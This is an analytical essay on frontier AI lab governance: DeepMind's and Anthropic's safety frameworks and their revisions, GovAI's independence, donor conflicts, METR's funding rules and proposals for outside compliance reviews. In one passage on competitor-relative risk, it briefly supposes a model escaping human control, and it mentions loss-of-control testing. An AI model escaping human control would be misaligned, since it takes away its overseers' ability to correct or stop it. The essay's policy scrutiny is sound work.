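The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the public release of a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The rule's strength depends on who gives that approval, but the document doesn't identify the body, and its section on governance is a single paragraph.

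*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, criticises the section for leaving out who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. It also criticises the vague role of outside experts, whom the company may consult "as needed". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Dafoe or his team has a vote, gives advice that others can overrule, or only supplies the test results.

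The approving body can also judge a release acceptable partly because other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, so DeepMind's own model would add little risk. Suppose five companies have models that could each give a terrorist the same help. Every company after the first to release could say, perhaps correctly, that its release changes almost nothing. But if all five reasoned this way before any of them had released a model, the public could face a danger that none of them would have accepted responsibility for creating.

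An episode in 2025 suggests that a team that oversees tests may have little control over what the company publishes. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. At the Seoul summit, the company had promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments. A DeepMind spokesperson said the model had gone through testing before release. If so, the team may have done its job while the company failed to publish the results.

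DeepMind later published much more. For Gemini 3 Pro, it used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement to work out how someone might use the model to build a weapon. It warned that its estimates of the harm were highly uncertain because there is so little historical evidence. Luca Righetti did similar work on epidemics at GovAI, so a researcher from the institute would have useful experience.

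Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes testing by outside organisations. The company found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but that the whole process had not accelerated significantly.

The fuller reporting may be due more to legislation than to former GovAI staff. The EU's Code of Practice, which Google signed in 2025, calls for safety and security reports on the most capable models. A company that must show a regulator its risk assessments has a strong reason to write them down, whoever runs its governance team.

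### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic was the first of the three labs to publish a safety framework, but it has the fewest known governance alumni who could have shaped its framework. Anne le Roux joined from GovAI several months before the Responsible Scaling Policy came out in September 2023. As chief of staff to the company's president, she was well placed to influence the policy, though that isn't evidence that she did. Emma Bluemke joined only in 2024.

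ARC Evals had a clearer part in the policy. Two of Anthropic's founders already knew FHI's ideas from working on the malicious-use report, and Le Roux and Bluemke most likely joined a company already committed to managing these risks.

The original policy listed levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

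Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two revisions in 2025, one in March and one in May. The March version split the threshold for automating AI research in two, one for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher and one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In May, shortly before a security standard against model theft first came into force, the company narrowed the range of employees it had to guard against under that standard.

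### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic made the biggest revision to the policy on 24 February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause. It described the new version as the result of more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

Williams and Freund set out the company's two main reasons. First, if Anthropic stopped to add protections while its competitors carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Second, the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model was dangerous. If it declared that a model had reached a threshold, it would have to add expensive protections or even stop, so staff with ambiguous test results had an incentive to conclude that the model fell just short.

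The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if it can do so at a similar cost.

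Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a promise of more information. It publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. In the report, it explains how much risk its models pose overall and how much they add to the risk from other companies' models. In the example of the five companies, each would have to publish the large total as well as its own small addition, which would expose the reasoning. If Anthropic relies partly on the smaller figure to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

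Holden Karnofsky led the work on this version. He came from Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder, rather than GovAI itself. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. So someone from the same network did play a large part in a major decision at Anthropic, but he argued for giving up a safety commitment.

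This fits poorly with the theory that people from the network bring their donors' caution into the labs. It fits the theory of industry capture better, particularly as Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and so had a financial interest in the company. But in his writing before he joined, he had proposed that companies delay a model if the right safeguards weren't ready, and had also suggested escape clauses for when a less careful competitor was close behind. He says he always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, which now looks unlikely to be strong enough. Capture might explain why he gave up on pausing so readily, but he already had the idea of an exception before he joined.

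Anthropic might well have made the same change without him. DeepMind had reached a similar position a year earlier, with different people in charge. In February 2025 it called security a collective-action problem and argued that one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. In 2026 it recommended its highest security level for models that can fully automate AI research, but said the whole field would have to adopt it. Both labs faced the same competitive pressure, which probably explains their similar positions better than any one employee's views do.

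Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they preferred an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also thought the company had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They still worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and that Anthropic would continue to be mostly judging itself.

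They are right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep offers little protection. But the old promise still had some value, because breaking it would have been a public event. If a company promises only to publish a report on a model's dangers before releasing it, the release breaks no promise, so regulators and journalists have less reason to react.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, with version 3.1 taking effect in April 2026 and version 3.4 reached by 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to redactions and to how the company reviews its reports. It also describes a review before staff start using a new model. The review closes part of an important gap, since a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company before anyone outside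 had access to it.

### Whether a formal role made influence last

DeepMind's experience somewhat supports the idea that a team's influence lasts longer when it has a formal part in release decisions. Dafoe's group oversees tests that the company must run before it can release a new frontier model, so executives need its work even if they don't want its advice. He has stayed for about five years, and his responsibilities have grown. Brundage's last job at OpenAI was advisory, so the company could break up his team without interrupting releases.

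A weakness of the comparison is that the two men started from different positions. Hassabis was asking Dafoe for advice before he hired him. A chief executive tends to give a trusted adviser a larger formal role and let him keep it, so Dafoe's role may be more a result of his influence than a cause of it. Seeing what happened to the group under a chief executive who didn't know him would help separate the two.

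The OpenAI board's defeat also shows that formal power isn't enough. Toner and McCauley had much more of it than Dafoe has, but using it meant confronting almost everyone else at the company at once. A team that reviews each model can ask for another test or a tighter safeguard many times a year without forcing anyone to choose sides. Its influence is easier to keep because each request disrupts the company little. That suggests a limit, since a request to cancel an important model would be far more disruptive and might meet the kind of resistance the board met.

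Anthropic had more detailed procedures than OpenAI or DeepMind, including an officer responsible for the policy and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. The 2026 revision kept those procedures but dropped the promise to pause. A lab can follow its own rules and still rewrite them when they become too burdensome, so a formal role in applying the rules is worth less without a say in changing them. Dafoe and Barnhart had that say in DeepMind's second framework, and Karnofsky had it in Anthropic's third.

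OpenAI's system cards suggest that influence can also last when people outside a lab come to expect a practice. OpenAI kept publishing the cards after the teams that introduced them were gone, even though those teams had no known power to stop a release. By 2024 other companies were publishing similar documents, and customers and journalists expected them, so a lab that stopped publishing them would attract attention, as Google did in 2025.

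According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on these frameworks. California would still require OpenAI and DeepMind to publish one even if they dissolved their governance teams. But the state doesn't require a framework to include a promise to pause, so the companies decide whether to make one.

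## Whether the institutes stayed independent of the labs

An institute can lose its independence even if its researchers never leave, because the people who run it or pay for it may have an interest in a lab. GovAI is the best case to examine because its founder joined DeepMind while still helping to lead the institute.

### Dafoe's two jobs

As GovAI prepared to leave Oxford in 2021, it announced that Allan Dafoe, who by then worked at DeepMind, would co-lead it. On the EA Forum, a commenter called ofer objected that this looked like a "severe conflict of interest". DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and many rules for AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included how a state might take control of private AI companies, and ofer asked how Dafoe's job would affect that work.

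Markus Anderljung replied for GovAI that it would keep studying regulation but had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest. He expected people with a clear conflict to withdraw from decisions about a job candidate or a piece of research, such as a ranking of how responsibly the labs behaved. GovAI also wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. He described most of its policy work so far as cautious and said it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation.

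The commenter, ofer, first wrote that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price, but struck out "legally" 90 minutes later. In January 2022 ofer withdrew the whole claim as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. Alphabet has a class of shares with ten votes each, held mainly by its founders and early investors, that carries about 61% of the votes, and those shareholders could choose to accept a lower share price. The objection still holds, because a company can prefer light regulation without a legal duty to do so.

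Dafoe's formal power at GovAI then shrank. He became president and later chaired the advisory board, while Ben Garfinkel, as director, had the final say on most decisions.

GovAI took a firmer position on regulation after Dafoe's move. In 2023 Anderljung was a lead author on the paper that proposed licences for the most capable models. Critics thought licences would protect companies like Google, so the paper doesn't prove that GovAI was independent. But a licensing body could also have stopped DeepMind from releasing a model, which is some evidence that GovAI didn't publish the paper on DeepMind's behalf.

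### What GovAI's rules cover

GovAI published its rules after the exchange. Staff and affiliates must withdraw from any decision in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. If the conflict is strong, they must also avoid sharing opinions or anything else that could bias the decision. GovAI "currently" accepts no donations from for-profit organisations. It also does not accept any donation that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy.

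The second part of the recusal rule is the most useful, because a founder can influence a decision without voting on it by telling former colleagues what he thinks. If GovAI wanted to publish a paper criticizing DeepMind and judged Dafoe's conflict to be strong, he would have to keep his opinion to himself as well as leave the decision to others.

However, GovAI doesn't define "moderate" or "strong", or explain who decides which applies. The rules also concern decisions, but some of the most likely pressures on a researcher don't involve a decision they could withdraw from. For example, a fellow who is writing about DeepMind's safety framework and hopes to apply for a job there in six months could choose a gentler topic or leave out her harshest paragraph. The rules don't mention job applications, set a waiting period before someone joins a lab, or ask staff to disclose any shares they own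 in one.

GovAI has also been slow to update the page. In a comment on GovAI's 2021 review, ofer pointed out that the page's list of funders seemed out of date, and GovAI agreed. In May 2026 the page still described Effective Ventures as GovAI's fiscal sponsor, although that arrangement ended in 2024. The outdated page makes it hard for outsiders to know which rules are in force, though it doesn't mean that staff ignore them.

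The same comment included a question about a donor that had given through Effective Giving. GovAI removed the donor's name from the review, saying the donor wanted to stay anonymous. It described the donor as a non-profit whose money came from outside the AI industry, which readers can't verify without the name.

### Donors with a stake in a lab

GovAI's ban on company donations doesn't cover money from people who own part of a company. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have moved a $500 million stake in the company into a non-profit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. In 2026, Kevin Bass, a critic writing on X, put their foundation's holding at more than $7 billion. Anthropic's rising value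 may explain much of the difference, but Fortune's figure is safer to rely on.

Some of the couple's money goes to GovAI. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a grant of $2.8 million, made a month after another award. The June grant alone equals nearly a quarter of what GovAI spent in 2025, though GovAI may not have spent the whole grant that year.

Lab employees are another possible source of funding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Anthropic's staff have become rich enough to fund much of the field. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review it. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. An institute that relied on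 donations from Anthropic employees could meet a narrow reading of that requirement and still have good reason not to upset them.

GovAI's rule against for-profit donors doesn't cover donations from individual lab employees. Its rule against compromising donations might, but GovAI would have to judge each case. Employees could also give indirectly. Coefficient Giving now runs funds for particular causes and invites outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. If an Anthropic engineer gave to its AI safety fund and the fund then supported GovAI, GovAI would receive the money as a grant from a non-profit.

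Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also had little idea how much Anthropic's donors would give, because each decides individually. That makes a coordinated attempt to influence the institutes less likely, but many donors with similar jobs and views could have the same effect without coordinating. They might readily fund research on testing models and give little to a group that wants Anthropic to stop building them.

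### METR's stricter rules

METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has also turned down donations that could make it look biased. METR's *Why donate?* goes further and rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

METR has also described a looser policy. In the forum post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder was open to donations from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of METR's funding. The rule on the donation page is easier to check, because an outsider would need to know only where the donor worked.

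METR has a different weakness, since labs let it access and use their models for free in its research. It could hardly do its job otherwise, but a lab that disliked its findings could make its work harder. METR says its reports on companies disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. GovAI's researchers can do much of their work from public documents, so they depend less on a lab's cooperation.

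GovAI's policy is closer to that of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which also refuses money from for-profit organisations and any funding it believes might compromise its independence, but accepts donations from individuals. Transformer found that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs, and that several safety non-profits have no published policy on donations from lab employees.

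### From advisers to directors

In 2021, four of the five members of GovAI's first advisory board held positions at a lab or at GovAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy. Dafoe worked at DeepMind, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. The fifth member was Toby Ord.

By the end of 2025 the board had legal authority over GovAI, and none of its members worked at a lab. GovAI listed the members as Ord, McCauley, Toner, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. McCauley and Toner had lost their seats on OpenAI's board after voting to remove its chief executive, so they are unlikely to be lenient toward that company.

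Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ord all work at universities, so academics have the kind of majority that Anderljung had hoped to avoid. An academic majority matters less for independence than an industry majority would. Toner is still an indirect link to Google, because she was CSET's interim executive director in 2025, when Google.org was one of its largest donors.

GovAI's team page lists the same five directors, with Dafoe only as an affiliate. Joslyn Barnhart and other DeepMind researchers have also been affiliates. Affiliates can't outvote anyone, so the formal conflict that ofer complained about has largely gone. But they are still colleagues, and a GovAI researcher might want to keep their good opinion.

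### Criticism of safeguards that depend on competitors

GovAI's published work is a better test of its independence than its rules are. In 2025 it gave AI companies private feedback on their safety frameworks and also published criticism of those frameworks. It hasn't published the feedback, so outsiders can't tell whether it was as critical as its published work.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues criticised six companies by name: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six companies' safety frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released. A company could therefore weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that this would add little to the total danger.

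To justify that claim, a company would have to show that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic was unsure whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold when it released the model with stronger protections. It would know far less about a competitor's model, and some of the competitor's safeguards may be secret.

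The third step is the hardest. The argument that a second dangerous model changes nothing assumes that a terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. He might use a better-known but slightly less capable model, and succeed only because its maker had weakened its safeguards. Other risks grow with every release. If one model had a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing a second like it could roughly double the chance that one escapes.

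Williams and colleagues also worry that one careless company could set the standard for everyone, or that many small reductions in safety measures could add up without anyone noticing. They point out that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

This is substantial criticism of the labs that hire GovAI's alumni, and it covers Dafoe's area of work. Williams and colleagues trace DeepMind's use of the idea to the second version of its framework, which, according to DeepMind, Barnhart helped develop and Dafoe helped lead. They published their criticism four months after GovAI's $2.8 million grant from a foundation whose founders have a large stake in Anthropic, another of the companies criticised.

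Their conclusion is milder than their analysis. They think the practice needs more scrutiny before anyone accepts it as good practice, but they don't ask companies to drop it, and they leave possible government responses to later papers. They thank Anne le Roux, who had moved from GovAI to Anthropic, for her comments. One of the five authors, Jonas Freund, was once an intern on DeepMind's public policy team. Comments from someone at a criticised company can make a paper more accurate or soften its criticism, and an outsider would need the earlier drafts to know which happened here.

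Other researchers made criticisms similar to GovAI's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards together. It also objects that most companies only say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and that it's unclear who could veto a decision. Not all the labs acted on GovAI's criticism, since DeepMind's 2026 framework still lets the company take other companies' models into account.

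### Outside checks on the labs

A few months earlier, GovAI researchers had proposed a way to check whether labs follow their own frameworks. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggested that companies hire independent reviewers, who would assess only whether a company had kept its promises. The paper leaves aside whether those promises were good enough.

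Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have hidden from senior managers. They also warn that reviewers could leak secrets or go easy on a large client to keep its business, and that employees might stay quiet to protect their pay or for fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. They add that some promises are too vague to check, such as Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions.

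The paper offers companies three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, a company could hire a large accounting firm, show it little more than public documents and organisation charts, and change nothing in response. It could then announce that a review had taken place. Homewood and colleagues admit that the announcement would give outsiders very little assurance.

At the highest level, the reviewers would include technical experts and could examine the models themselves. The company would publish a summary of the findings and delay some work until it complied in the areas it considered most important. Homewood and colleagues write that delaying work until the company complied in every area would create the greatest incentive to fix problems, but they don't recommend this at any level.

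A sceptic could reasonably say that labs would find this advice easy to accept. The paper covers only voluntary reviews and leaves the question of how governments could require them to later research. Its defenders could answer that few companies had promised any such review at the time, so a modest first step was more likely to happen than a demanding one. METR has an interest in the proposal too, as one of the possible reviewers the paper names, and one of the authors worked there.

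### Topics GovAI leaves out

Williams and Homewood's papers show that GovAI will criticise labs, but it could still avoid the subjects that most threaten the labs. GovAI's report for 2025 lists 28 publications and eight shorter outputs. None of the titles mentions competition law, copyright, the labs' lobbying, developers' legal liability or a halt to building more capable systems. None of these works is a ranking of companies, the example Anderljung used in 2021. This is only a rough check, because a paper can cover a subject without naming it in the title.

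The institutes' work on regulation would not suit a lab that wanted to be left alone. A report on British policy proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI, and Peter Wills argued for government supervision of frontier developers. In a survey that GovAI ran with the OECD, experts generally thought that several groups should help set the thresholds for dangerous AI.

GovAI had also covered some of the missing subjects before. Cullen O'Keefe wrote a report for it on how national security might affect competition cases in AI, and Jide Alaga's paper proposed that developers pause together after finding dangerous capabilities. Alaga's paper came out after Dafoe moved to DeepMind, so the move can't explain why coordinated pausing is missing in 2025.

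Researchers' interests could explain the gaps just as well. GovAI had 17 people on its research team by the end of 2025, and they also worked on jobs, data centres and biological weapons. Lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI are better placed to write about liability. It would be more worrying if someone had blocked a GovAI researcher's proposed paper on, say, Google's market power, but there is no public evidence of that.

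The gaps still affect what policymakers hear. A policymaker who relied on GovAI alone would learn a lot about how to improve a safety framework and much less about whether a few companies should have so much power.

### Limits on what former OpenAI staff could say

People who return from a lab to an institute could be the lab's best-informed critics if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's secret non-disparagement agreements could prevent former employees from criticizing the company. OpenAI then dropped the agreements and released former employees who had already signed, except those whose agreements also bound the company.

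Jade Leung and O'Keefe, who had both come to OpenAI from GovAI, left before the change, Leung in 2023 and O'Keefe in April 2024. There is no public record of whether either signed. Both kept their ties to GovAI, and if either had signed, they would not have been free to explain any silence about OpenAI.

A secret agreement of this kind also damages trust in people who never signed it. If a former employee published a paper that was gentle on OpenAI, readers couldn't tell whether she thought well of the company or had promised not to criticize it. GovAI's recusal rule wouldn't have solved the problem, because a researcher bound to secrecy couldn't have told her colleagues about the conflict.

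Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after it had dropped the agreements. Seven months later he co-authored the paper on compliance reviews, which uses OpenAI's first safety framework as an example of a promise too vague to check. He could criticise the company openly but, like any former employee, still had to protect its confidential information. That can be a serious limit in this field, where the most useful evidence is often an unpublished test result or an account of who overruled whom before a release.
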